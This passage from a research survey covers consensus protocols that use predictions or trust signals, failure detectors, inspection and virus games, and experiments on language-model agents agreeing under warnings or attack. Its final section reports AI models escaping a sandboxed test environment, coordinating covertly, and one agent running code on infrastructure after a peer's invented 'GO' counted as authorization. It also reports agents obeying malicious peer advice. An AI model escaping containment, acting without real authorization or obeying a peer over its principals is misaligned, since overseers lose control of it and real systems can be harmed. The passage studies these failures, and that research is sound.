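In the earlier example, the process that starts with 4 can catch up with those that start with 7, which it could not do under the 2025 method. Giannoulea and colleagues prove that all honest processes choose the same honest leader within k + 1 iterations, provided that k is less than the guaranteed minimum number of honest processes. The whole protocol ends within min(t + 1, f + 2, k + 2) iterations.

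This explicit bound makes it possible to count rounds. As they write it, an iteration takes nine rounds of communication: six for three runs of graded consensus, two for the leaders' values and one for the announcements. The initial vote takes one more. A good early-stopping protocol without predictions needs at most f + 2 rounds, which is 32 in the example. The same 210 wrong bits give very different results:

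| How the 210 errors fall | Misclassified peers | Rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| evenly on all 100 peers | 0 | 19 |
| everyone suspects the same three honest peers | 3 | 19 |
| everyone trusts the same three faulty peers | 3 | 46 |
| concentrated on as many peers as possible | 10 | 109 |
| no predictions | – | 32 |

The second and third rows show how the two kinds of error differ. If everyone wrongly suspects the same honest peers, those peers never become candidates, and the processes use another honest leader. The general bound would allow 46 rounds here, but the protocol finds a common honest leader in its first iteration. Faulty peers that everyone trusts can each waste an iteration. False suspicion does slow the protocol when only some processes share it, because the suspected peer is then a candidate for some and not for others.

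In a network of 100, going from "order 30" to "order 3" may therefore not make agreement any faster. The constants matter much less with 10,000 processes. If 3,000 of them are faulty and each honest process is again wrong about three peers, there are still at most ten misclassified peers and 109 rounds, compared with 3,002 without predictions.

The simple protocol sends more bits than the one with overlapping groups, though a variant that exchanges only the first part of each list avoids the n³ communication required by the vote. The table below omits logarithmic factors. P is 1 + min(B/n, f), and κ is the length of a signature in bits.

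| Protocol | Signatures | Errors at which it keeps its speed | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | no | up to n^1.5 | n³ |
| Ben-David and colleagues | yes | any number | n⁴κ |
| Dzulfikar and Gilbert, revised with Dufay | no | any number | n² |
| Dzulfikar and Gilbert, revised with Dufay | yes | any number | n²κ |
| Giannoulea and colleagues, shorter lists | no | any number | n²P |

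These protocols all use predictions to save time, whereas Dallot and colleagues use them to tolerate more faulty processes, as described in "Tolerating more dishonest peers with a list of suspects".

### Failure detectors

Computer scientists studied unreliable lists of suspects long before 2025. In the 1990s, Chandra and Toueg proposed failure detectors for asynchronous networks, where messages can take any length of time. They considered crashes, in which a process stops and sends nothing more. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that the difficulty in such a network is telling a crashed process from a slow one. Processes that wait for a crashed leader will wait forever, but if they give up on a leader that is only slow, they may decide without it.

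A failure detector gives each process a list of peers that it currently suspects of having crashed. It may suspect a process that is merely slow and remove it from the list when a message arrives, and it may do this many times. *Asynchronous Implementation of Failure Detectors with partial connectivity and unknown participants* sets out the two properties of one widely used class:

- Strong completeness: after some time, every correct process permanently suspects every process that has crashed.
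- Eventual weak accuracy: after some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

The processes therefore come to suspect every dead process, but they may also keep suspecting some living ones. Chandra and Toueg proved that consensus is possible despite crashes if a majority of the processes survive and at least one living process is free of suspicion, as *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) recounts. When that process takes its turn as leader, the others wait long enough to hear its proposal.

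A classification prediction has no such guarantee. The processes receive it once, at the start, and it may be wrong about every process and never be corrected. The protocols above can tolerate this because they run in synchronous networks, where agreement is possible without any list, so the predictions only have to save time. In an asynchronous network, a deterministic protocol cannot guarantee consensus if even one process may crash. The failure detector has to make agreement possible, so the protocol cannot finish until the detector's suspicions are good enough.

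Dishonest peers are also harder to detect than crashed ones. A crashed process stays silent, so a detector that keeps waiting will eventually suspect it permanently. Malkhi and Reiter extended failure detectors to Byzantine faults, but these detectors can act only on misbehaviour that shows up in the messages, so they cannot detect a Byzantine process that has not yet misbehaved. A prediction can draw on evidence from outside the protocol, such as a peer's record elsewhere, so it may identify a dishonest peer before it misbehaves.

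Partially synchronous networks, which only eventually start delivering messages on time, fall between the two settings. Dzulfikar and Gilbert leave open whether classification predictions can speed up agreement in these networks, though they expect many of their techniques to carry over.

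## Tolerating more dishonest peers with a list of suspects

The protocols in the previous section use a list of suspects only to save time. Without signatures, they still need more than two-thirds of the processes to be honest, however good the list is. In May 2026, Dallot and colleagues found that a list can let a protocol tolerate more dishonest processes, but only if the protocol gives up some of the protection it would have had without a list.

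Honest processes that all know who is faulty can run the protocol among themselves. But if the list names 80 of 100 processes as faulty, the remaining group of 20 is easy to corrupt. If seven of those 20 are actually faulty, they make up more than a third of the group, and an unsigned protocol can fail even if the other 80 processes are all honest.

### Padding the list

The protocol therefore sets a minimum size for the group. Its designer chooses a trust parameter α, the share of faulty processes the protocol should tolerate when the list is correct. The group starts with every process the shared list marks as honest. If that is too few, suspects are added in numerical order until the group has at least 3(1 − α)n/2 − 1 members. The group then runs an ordinary agreement protocol, and the processes outside it wait and adopt the value that enough members report.

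With n = 100 and α = 0.8, the group must have at least 29 members. If 80 processes are faulty and the list is correct, the group contains the 20 honest processes and nine suspects. Nine is less than a third of 29, so the protocol works. If the list is arbitrarily wrong, nine faulty processes still make up less than a third of the group even if they all get in, but ten could make up more than a third.

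With signatures, an honest majority is enough, and the minimum size is 2(1 − α)n − 1, or 39. A correct list then gives 20 honest members and 19 suspects, and the protocol survives 19 faulty processes with any list. A higher α buys more tolerance with a correct list at the cost of less with a wrong one:

| α (n = 100) | Faulty processes survived, correct list | Wrong list, unsigned | Wrong list, signed |
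|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 24 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4 | 9 |
| no list | – | 33 | 49 |

At α = 0.8 without signatures, the list helps when between 34 and 80 processes are faulty and the list is good. It hurts when between 10 and 33 are faulty and the list is bad, because a protocol with no list would have worked. Operators who are confident that fewer than 34 processes are faulty have no reason to take this risk. An attacker who can write the list needs only ten faulty processes to break the protocol, compared with 34 without a list.

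### Why no backup can take over

The faster protocols avoided this kind of trade-off by running two methods side by side, one that uses the list and one that ignores it. Dallot and colleagues prove that no similar approach can work here.

Suppose an unsigned protocol survives 80 faulty processes out of 100 when the list is correct. Divide the processes into groups A and B, with ten members each, and C, with 80. Everyone holds a list that marks A and B as honest and C as faulty. Now consider three situations:

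| Situation | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest, input 0 | honest, input 1 | faulty |
| 2 | honest, input 0 | faulty | honest, input 0 |
| 3 | faulty | honest, input 1 | honest, input 1 |

In situation 1, C's members behave towards A like honest processes with input 0, and towards B like honest processes with input 1. In the other two situations, whichever group is faulty behaves as it did in situation 1.

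A receives the same messages in situations 1 and 2. In situation 2 every honest process starts with 0, so validity requires A to decide 0, and A must therefore also decide 0 in situation 1. By the same reasoning, B must decide 1 in situations 1 and 3. But then A and B disagree in situation 1, where the protocol is supposed to work. A protocol that does work in situation 1 must therefore fail in situation 2 or 3, where the list is wrong and only ten processes are faulty. The padded protocol tolerates nine faulty processes when the list is wrong, which is the most that any protocol that works in situation 1 can tolerate.

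The argument also rules out a backup. A member of A would have to notice that the list was wrong and start the backup, but A's members receive the same messages whether the list is right or wrong. The faster protocols could check for agreement because they always had enough honest processes to make the check reliable, but a protocol meant to tolerate 80 faulty processes out of 100 may not have enough.

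Signatures let a protocol tolerate more faulty processes, but they don't remove the tradeoff between correct and wrong lists. Suppose 80 processes have input 0, the other 20 have input 1, and the list marks only the 20 as honest. If the 80 are faulty, the 20 must decide 1. If the 20 are faulty and the list is wrong, the 80 must decide 0. If nobody is faulty, each group receives the same signed messages as when the other group was faulty, so the two groups make different decisions. A protocol that tolerates 80 faulty processes with a correct list therefore cannot also tolerate 20 faulty processes with every wrong list.

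### What each error costs

Dallot and colleagues prove that the unsigned protocol with α = 0.8 can tolerate 80 faulty processes when the list has no errors. Each of the first 19 errors lowers that number by at most one, to 61, and each further error lowers it by up to two until it reaches nine. With 33 errors the protocol can still tolerate 33 faulty processes, the same as a protocol with no list, so the list is useful even when it is wrong about almost a third of the network.

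Their bound counts false trust and false suspicion together, but the two do different damage:

| Errors in the shared list | Faulty processes survived if all errors are false suspicion | If all are false trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 75 | 80 |
| 10 | 70 | 79 |
| 19 | 61 | 61 |
| 30 | 50 | 39 |

Each false suspicion removes an honest process from the group, and padding may replace it with a faulty one. The first nine faulty processes trusted by mistake do no harm, because they take places that padding would have given to suspects anyway. After that, every faulty member needs two more honest ones to outweigh it. False suspicion is therefore the worse mistake when there are few errors, but false trust becomes worse when there are many.

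Dallot and colleagues state that with signatures, every two errors reduce the number of faulty processes the protocol can tolerate by one, so with ten errors it could still tolerate 75. This is too optimistic when the errors are false suspicions, because their proof leaves out the faulty processes that padding adds. If 75 processes are faulty and the list wrongly suspects ten of the 25 honest ones, the group starts with 15 honest members. Padding it to 39 can add 24 faulty ones, which gives them a majority. With ten false suspicions, the protocol is safe only up to 70 faulty processes, the same as without signatures. False trust does much less harm with signatures, and up to 19 cases of it do not reduce resilience at all.

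### Private lists

All these figures assume that every process has the same list. If each process makes its own list, and the lists may be arbitrarily wrong, most of the benefit disappears. Dallot and colleagues prove that if a protocol can tolerate half the processes being faulty when the lists are right, it guarantees nothing when they are wrong, even with signatures.

Suppose 50 of 100 processes have input 0 and the other 50 have input 1. If the second group is faulty and the first group's lists correctly identify it, the first group must decide 0. If the first group is faulty and the second group's lists correctly identify it, the second group must decide 1. If all 100 are honest, each group may still have lists that wrongly identify the other as faulty. Each group then receives the same messages as when the other was faulty, so the first decides 0 and the second decides 1. False lists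 on both sides can therefore cause disagreement even when no process is faulty.

A shared list prevents this particular split because it cannot lead each group to ignore the other. With private lists, the processes cannot fix the problem by exchanging lists and voting, as the faster protocols do, because voting doesn't help when half the voters may be lying. For unsigned protocols designed to tolerate faults in between a third and a half of the processes, nobody yet knows whether private lists can help without removing all protection against errors.

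### Lists with a guaranteed limit on errors

In the split between two groups of 50, every process is wrong about half the network. Ben-David's protocol of November 2026 excludes such cases by assuming that each honest process is wrong about at most k peers. The lists may still differ. The protocol uses no signatures and tolerates t faulty processes whenever n ≥ t + 4k + 1. If everyone is known to share one list, a simpler method needs only n ≥ t + 3k + 1. For 100 processes, this gives:

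| Most errors in any honest process's list | Faulty processes tolerated, private lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 84 |
| 10 | 59 | 69 |

With private lists, the protocol tolerates more than the usual 33 faulty processes as long as k is at most 16.

Each process ranks everyone, with the peers it trusts first, in numerical order. If k = 5, it listens only to the first 21 (4k + 1). With at most 79 faulty processes, there are at least 21 honest ones. Five errors can exclude at most five of the 21 lowest-numbered honest processes from any process's selection, so each process listens to at least 16 of them. Any two honest processes therefore listen to at least 11 of the same honest peers.

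This overlap prevents contradictory results. A process accepts a value only if at least 16 of its 21 peers report it, so at most five of the 11 shared peers did not report it and at least six did. If another process accepted a different value, at least six of the same 11 would have reported that one. Since six plus six is more than 11, at least one honest process would have reported both values, which honest processes do not do.

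When the processes share a list, the first 16 on it run an ordinary agreement protocol, and the others decide after receiving six matching announcements. At most five of the 16 can be faulty, so at least one of the six announcements comes from an honest process.

If the lists contain more errors than the assumed limit, honest processes can reach different decisions. Suppose 16 intruders hold the lowest numbers and have behaved so well that every list marks them as honest. Every honest process then listens to all 16. A process that ranks too low to take part in the discussion decides as soon as 16 of the peers it listens to announce the same result. The intruders can therefore behave perfectly until the critical round, then announce 0 to one such process and 1 to another. Those two processes decide differently, even though a protocol with no list would have tolerated 33 intruders.

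This can happen even if the list is accurate at the start, because the limit applies to every process that becomes faulty by the end of the run. An attacker who takes over six trusted machines halfway through breaks the assumption that k is 5. Dallot and colleagues' protocol is safer in this respect. At α = 0.8, it tolerates 75 faulty processes instead of 84 when a shared list has five errors, but it still tolerates nine however many errors there are.

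### Networks where each process declares whom it trusts

In some blockchain networks, such as Stellar and the XRP Ledger, each participant lists the nodes it trusts and counts only their votes. A Stellar participant treats a transaction as settled when a large enough majority of its chosen nodes agrees. Someone who registers a thousand false names gains no influence unless other participants choose to list them, so Stellar does not need members to prove that they have spent money or computing power.

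The theory of asymmetric trust describes each participant's choices by its quorums, which are the sets of processes whose agreement it accepts as sufficient. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* points out that these choices have to be compatible. If Alice relies only on her bank's machines and Bob only on his, the two groups can settle contradictory payments even if every machine is honest. To prevent this, every quorum of one process must overlap with every quorum of another, and the shared members must not all belong to a set that both processes think might fail together. Ben-David contrasts this with the bounded-error protocol, where the overlap follows from the limit on errors. In a network like Stellar, the overlap depends on the participants' choices.

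A process can be right to trust its peers and still gain little if those peers trust the wrong processes. In an example from Amores-Sesar and colleagues, process 1 needs only itself and process 2 to agree. Process 2 needs either 3 and 4 to agree with it, or 1, 3 and 5. If 3, 4 and 5 all fail, process 1 still has a working quorum, but process 2 does not. Because process 1 depends on process 2, protocols can then guarantee process 1 only simple tasks such as consistent broadcast.

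*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this called depth. An honest process has depth 1 if all members of one of its quorums are honest, depth 2 if all members of one of its quorums have depth at least 1, and so on. Consensus is impossible if no process has a depth above 1, and the best known protocol for networks with unlimited delays needs a process of depth 10.

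No single shared assumption could cover both the joint failure of processes 3, 4 and 5 and the failure of any one process. The private choices cover all these cases, but in most of them no process has enough depth for consensus. A simple rule that any four of the five must agree would support consensus after any single failure, including some where the private choices would not. This illustrates the earlier general result that private assumptions never allow consensus where a suitable shared one would not.

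To use that result, the processes have to construct the shared assumption. If everyone's choices are public, each process can do this by combining them. But in Stellar's model, each process knows only its own choices, and faulty processes can lie about theirs. Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open whether honest processes could find a suitable shared assumption in that model.

### Learning whom to trust from noisy signals

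Robots that communicate by radio can gather evidence about their peers while a protocol is running. If one machine sends messages under several names, a receiver can detect that the signals all arrive from the same pattern of directions. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) studies what such evidence makes possible when it is unreliable.

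In their model, the robots try to agree on a number, such as a direction of travel, by repeatedly averaging their values with their neighbours'. Each message comes with a score between 0 and 1, a noisy estimate of the probability that the sender is legitimate. For each neighbour, the receiver subtracts one half from every score and adds up the results. It includes that neighbour's value in the average only while the total is zero or more.

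The scores only need to average above 0.5 for legitimate neighbours and below 0.5 for malicious ones. If a legitimate neighbour's scores average 0.5 + d, the probability that its total is negative after m independent observations is at most exp(−2md²). For an average of 0.7, the bound is 1.8% after 50 observations and 0.03% after 100. An average of 0.6 requires four times as many observations for the same bound. The same bound applies to the probability of trusting a malicious neighbour whose scores average 0.5 − d.

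Yemini and colleagues prove that every legitimate robot almost surely eventually classifies all its neighbours correctly. The legitimate robots then converge on a common value if they form a connected network among themselves. This holds however many malicious robots there are, whereas methods that judge peers only by the content of their messages tolerate only a limited number. The guarantee depends on the quality of the scores, much as Ben-David's depends on the limit on errors.

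Malicious robots can pull the average towards their own values before the others identify them, so convergence does not ensure a good result. Yemini and colleagues therefore have robots observe one another for a while before they start averaging. If scores average 0.7 for honest robots and 0.3 for malicious ones, 29 more observations reduce the bound on the distortion by a factor of ten. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) instead has robots start averaging at once, but give extra weight to their own initial values while they are unsure about their neighbours.

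For some tasks, even one malicious message may be too many. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) reverse the starting assumption, so that a robot ignores each neighbour until the evidence in that neighbour's favour is strong. Their statistical test lets a robot check the evidence after every observation while keeping the overall risk of a false positive within a limit the user chooses, such as 5%.

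They tested the method with five legitimate robots and three malicious ones. Each malicious robot used two extra false identities, making nine malicious identities in all. The new method let in no malicious messages. Over 35 trials, an earlier method that initially trusted neighbours let in an average of 70.3, and the robots using it settled on a direction outside the range of the legitimate robots' starting directions in every trial.

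The method's drawback was that robots temporarily suspected legitimate peers. With the 5% limit, the robots needed about 40 observations per link to classify everyone correctly, compared with 24 for the earlier method. They also needed about 21 observations, instead of two, before the trusted links first connected all five legitimate robots. With a 1% limit, correct classification took 51 observations.

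A false identity can't raise its score by behaving well, because the evidence comes from the radio signal rather than the messages, so a patient attacker loses one advantage. However, the signal shows only whether several names share a machine, so it would not expose a hijacked robot that uses only its own name. Kaminsky and colleagues also warn that their guarantee fails if attackers can manipulate the detector into giving them scores above one half on average.

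They also assume that the same links are malicious throughout. A running total has the same weakness as a long trust record. If a robot's scores average 0.7 for 1,000 observations and then 0.3 after a takeover, its total stays positive for about another 1,000. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant threshold cannot identify attackers that misbehave only some of the time. It uses a threshold that changes over time and proves that legitimate agents eventually classify their neighbours correctly, but malicious values can still distort the result before then. Kaminsky and colleagues leave open how to exclude every malicious message when attacks can start or stop midway.

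## Knowing that some peers are dishonest but not which

An agent often has only a figure for the whole group, such as "about one in ten of these programs is lying", and no list of suspects or radio signal to single out particular peers. It then has to treat all its peers alike. The simplest use of the figure is to decide whether to check what they send.

Suppose a check reduces utility by c and always exposes a lie, while acting on an undetected lie reduces utility by L. If a share d of the peers is dishonest and always lies, and honest peers make no mistakes, acting without checks reduces utility by dL per message on average. Checking is better when d exceeds c/L. With c = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is 5%.

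| Dishonest peers | Cost of never checking | Cost of always checking | Cost if the agent knows who lies and checks only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 40 | 5 | 2 |

Knowing which peers are dishonest helps most at the threshold, where it saves 4.75 per message. When dishonest peers are very rare or very common, the agent already has a fairly good policy without this information.

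A wrong estimate of d does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. An agent that believes d is 1% when it is 10% loses 10 per message instead of 5, and one that believes d is 10% when it is 1% loses 5 instead of 1. Believing d is 40% when it is 10% does no harm, because the agent should check everyone in either case.

Honest mistakes are also a reason to check peers' reports. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes both liars and well-meaning agents that give wrong answers as Byzantine, because reliable agents cannot tell them apart. If honest peers are right only 90% of the time, as in the disk example, checking is worth the effort assumed here even if nobody lies.

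### Why checking changes the share of liars

The calculation treats d as fixed, but peers that expect checks have less reason to lie. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyses the standard model of this problem, in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to inspect.

In this example, suppose a peer gains 20 from any lie and loses 80 as a penalty if the agent catches the lie. If the agent checks a quarter of all messages, a lie brings the peer 20 − 80/4 = 0 on average, so the peer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The agent is indifferent about checking when 5% of messages are lies. Those two rates form the only equilibrium.

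Doubling the penalty to 160 halves the rate of checks to 12.5% but leaves the rate of lies at 5%, because if there were fewer lies, the agent would stop checking and peers would gain from lying again. Lowering the cost of a check to c = 1 does reduce lying, to an equilibrium rate of 1%.

The agent can do much better if it can commit to checking a set share of messages. If it checks 26% of them, peers no longer gain by lying, and the checks cost only 1.3 per message, compared with an expected cost of 5 in equilibrium. But once the lies stop, every check looks like a waste of money, so the agent needs some way to keep itself from abandoning the checks.

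In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, citizens and inspectors copy whichever of their fellows are doing better. When inspectors are very scarce and crime starts below the threshold, the population ends up consisting entirely of criminals. Inspectors do better at first by not inspecting, so the few there are give it up, and when crime has grown, none is still inspecting for the others to copy. When the numbers of citizens and inspectors are less unequal, a large penalty helps to eliminate crime, contrary to the equilibrium result.

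Deterrence works only on peers that weigh the gain from a lie against the penalty. It does not prevent honest mistakes or stop an intruder who will accept any penalty to cause damage.

### A warning that protects the group

In this example, only the agent that runs a check benefits from it, but in many networks one agent's precautions also protect others. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studied this case with a game about computer viruses.

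The players are computers in a rectangular grid. Each can buy protection for 1 or go without. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads between unprotected neighbours, and each infected player loses L. A grid of 99 rows and 10 columns has 990 players. If L = 10, a player in a connected patch of k unprotected players catches the virus with probability k/990, so it expects to lose k/99. It will go without protection as long as its patch has at most 99 members, because its chance of infection is then at most 1/10, the same c/L threshold as before.

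Suppose every player in every second column buys protection. The others form five strips of 99 players. Each unprotected player expects to lose exactly 1, and nobody gains by switching. The total cost is 990, the same as if everyone had bought protection. Protecting every third row would cost the group only 463, but a selfish player in a protected row would drop its protection, because it would then join a patch of 41 and expect to lose only 0.41. The price of anarchy measures this waste as the ratio of the cost of the worst selfish equilibrium to the lowest possible cost.

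Now suppose three players are malicious. They falsely claim to have protection, and they want the selfish players' total cost to be as high as possible. If nobody suspects them, they can sit in three of the protected columns and join four strips into one patch of 399, which raises that cost to 2,187.

The price of malice is the cost of the worst equilibrium with malicious players divided by the cost of the worst equilibrium without them, so here it is at least 2.2. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that when players don't know that malicious players exist, the price of malice is on the order of 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL) for b below L/2 − 1, where b is the number of malicious players and s the number of selfish ones. With more malicious players, it is on the order of L.

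They then consider highly risk-averse selfish players who know b but not which players are malicious. Each assumes that the malicious players occupy the worst possible positions for itself. *Dynamics and Cooperation* (Schmid, 2008) describes an equilibrium for this case. In the example, all players in every second column buy protection as before, and three players in each remaining column also buy it, dividing that column into four stretches of 24. If all three were frauds, an unprotected player there would be in a patch of 99, the largest it will accept.

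When three malicious players are present, the selfish players' cost under this arrangement is at most 696, which is less than the 990 they might have incurred in a network with no malicious players. If they adopt the same arrangement because they wrongly believe some players are malicious, their cost is only 626.

Selfish players normally buy too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, but fear makes them buy more. Moscibroda and colleagues call the resulting gain the fear factor and define it as one divided by the price of malice.

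The gain depends on players exaggerating the danger. Each of the 987 selfish players acts as if the three malicious players were next to it, though they can't be next to everyone. If a player at one of the breaks assumed that the malicious players were placed at random among those claiming protection, it would expect to lose only about 0.65 without protection, and would drop its protection. Schmid expects that telling players roughly where the malicious ones are would also lower the fear factor, because most players would have less reason to cooperate.

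For aware players, Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the price of malice is at least (√π/48)(1 + bL/(2s)) when b is below n/(2L), where n is the total number of players. This bound is never below √π/48, so the fear factor cannot exceed 48/√π, or about 27. The proof does not show that any network comes near this limit.

Dabrowski (2006) objects in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy* that the analysis picks a different equilibrium for aware players than for unaware ones, with little justification. The choice matters a great deal in this grid, because aware players could also settle on an equilibrium that leaves only two strips of 96 unprotected, in the third and eighth columns. Everyone else stays protected for fear that three frauds could connect them to a strip.

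| Players' beliefs and arrangement | Cost with no malicious players | Cost with three |
|---|---|---|
| unaware, every second column protected | 990 | 2,187 |
| aware, other columns divided into stretches of 24 | 626 | 696 |
| aware, only two strips of 96 unprotected | 984 | 984 |

Because the definition compares worst equilibria, the fear factor for this grid is at most 1.006. Awareness can make the group much better off, but it won't necessarily do so. It does limit the damage, because an aware player plans for the worst case and can always buy safety for 1. Three malicious players can therefore never push the total above 987.

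Malicious players can also keep a group from settling. Schmid proves that two of them can always do this to unaware players by repeatedly switching their own protection on and off, and that one is enough in some networks.

### A warning that prevents agreement

Language-model agents can struggle to agree even when none are malicious, and warning them about dishonest peers can make it worse. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any other. In every round, it sent all the others a number and a written reason, read theirs, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus was valid if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

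With no malicious agent present, groups running Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when their prompts said that malicious agents might exist. Under the other prompt, they succeeded in 75.4% of runs and took about half as long. The smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of runs across both prompts. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

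Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as leaving out any reference to malicious agents, but the version they print states that all agents are honest and adds "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance. It has no neutral prompt, so it cannot show how much of the 16-point gap comes from each.

The voting instructions also differed. Reassured agents had to judge whether all agents were proposing the same number, while warned agents had to judge whether all the honest agents were, without knowing which agents were honest. If one number differs from the rest, a warned agent has to guess whether it comes from a liar, whom it can ignore, or from an honest peer, in which case the group needs another round.

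The sample size is unclear. The paper reports 600 runs across twelve combinations of model, group size and prompt, or 50 each, but elsewhere reports 25 runs per configuration. Each of the two percentages is probably based on 75 to 150 runs, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap at either size. Both models are small and date from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform.

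Berdoz and colleagues also added one to four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time, and they rarely stopped on an invalid result. This is partly because the attackers were told in their prompts that a missed deadline counted as a win and that voting to continue was "usually best". With four attackers among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent could delay the rest. The attackers also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is what makes Byzantine agreement hard.

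The paper reports a comparison of the two prompts only without attackers present. It therefore measures how much harm an unnecessary warning does, but not whether a warning helps when there are attackers.

### Filtering without judging anyone

Agents can guard against attackers without trying to identify them. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents play a similar number game, using the small model Llama 3.2 3B. They added a filter from classical control theory. Before an agent sees a round's proposals, the filter removes the f highest and the f lowest.

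If there are at most f attackers, they can't move an agent outside the range of honest proposals. Any of their proposals above every honest one must be among the f highest, so the filter removes them all. The same is true of proposals below every honest one. The filter works without identifying the attackers or considering any agent's past behaviour, but it does require an upper limit on the number of attackers.

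Without the filter, agreement became less likely as Anand and Pappas added attackers, even when there were few enough that a suitable protocol could guarantee success. Extra rounds did not help groups facing the larger attacks. With six attackers, unfiltered groups failed in all ten runs whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With the filter, nearly every group agreed.

Overestimating the number of attackers did no harm. Anand and Pappas set f to 6 and ran ten trials with each true number:

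| Attackers actually present | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row most closely matches the false alarm in the earlier experiment, because these honest agents also had prompts warning of possible attackers. The filter left them only the few middle proposals, which were close together. That made agreement easier, although every proposal the filter removed was honest.

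Several features of the test favoured the filter. It removes extreme values, and the attackers were instructed to push towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas accept that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. They also counted any common number as a success, whereas Berdoz and colleagues required one that an honest agent had started with. In a second network, where agents heard only from their neighbours, groups already did well without a filter, and a local version of it added little.

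Above all, it didn't matter which number the group chose. If fourteen sensors have missed a fire and the fifteenth correctly reports a high temperature, the same filter discards the one useful reading. Discarding an honest outlier is harmless only when the group doesn't need its information.

### Why caution helps one group and harms the other

In the virus game, a player warned that some peers are malicious can protect itself without knowing which ones they are and without anyone's cooperation. Its protection also shields its neighbours. Selfish players protect themselves too little, so some excess caution brings the group closer to its best arrangement.

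A warned agent in the number game can mostly just hesitate. It can refuse to adopt a number that others propose, or vote to continue when the group is ready to stop. Either choice delays everyone, and if there are no attackers the group gets nothing in return. Agreement requires agents to take up one another's proposals, so general suspicion removes the very thing the group depends on. (With a single adviser there is no group to hold up, and "How far language-model agents trust a peer without evidence" covers warnings of that kind.)

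In the virus game, too, more fear helps only up to a point. If the 990 players believed that 99 or more of them were malicious, every selfish player would buy protection. If no players were actually malicious, this mistaken belief would bring the total cost back to 990, the most that unaware players could have paid.

The filter lets agents in the number game take a precaution without delaying the others. For tasks where the agents can agree on any number, an operator who can bound the number of attackers but can't identify them should build that bound into a filter rather than rely on a warning in the prompt.

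## How far language-model agents trust a peer without evidence

The designer of a reputation system chooses a stranger's starting score. A language model's trust in strangers instead comes from training, and nobody sets it as a number, so researchers have to infer it from how the model handles messages it cannot verify.

Language-model agents sometimes trust a peer on very little evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, and they coordinated through an improvised message board. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes one agent that had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and ran the code. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et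 al., 2025) found that all 18 models tested carried out harmful requests from a peer agent, including the few that refused such requests from other sources.

### Advice from a stranger

Robinson and colleagues measured how far six recent models trust a peer without evidence: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked on three types of task. In web navigation, the agent followed links between real websites, shown as text, to find a safe game download without hitting a virus. In shopping, it chose the best of four listings, one of which was a real scam. In coding, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which properly repaired a security flaw.

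Another model, GPT-5, played the adviser. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent's prompt described the advice only as what "another player" thought the agent should do.

| Task type | Tasks | Solved with no adviser | With a malicious adviser | With a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
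| Shopping | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | – | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

On average, malicious advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Misled shoppers did worse than if they had picked a listing at random.

There were only 24 tasks, and the average gives the four web tasks as much weight as each set of ten. The largest drop was 75 points, when Claude Opus 4.8 went from solving three in four web navigation tasks to solving none. Comparisons between models are therefore unreliable, but the evidence for an overall effect is stronger because malicious advice lowered success in all 18 combinations of model and task type. It also lowered average success by 20 points on ten puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban.

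The models could often recognise bad advice when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action from −1 (defeats the goal) to 1 (best possible step). Ratings averaged −0.47 for the malicious adviser's suggestions and +0.54 for the helpful one's. The researchers conclude that the agents were able to judge the advice but were naively trusting.

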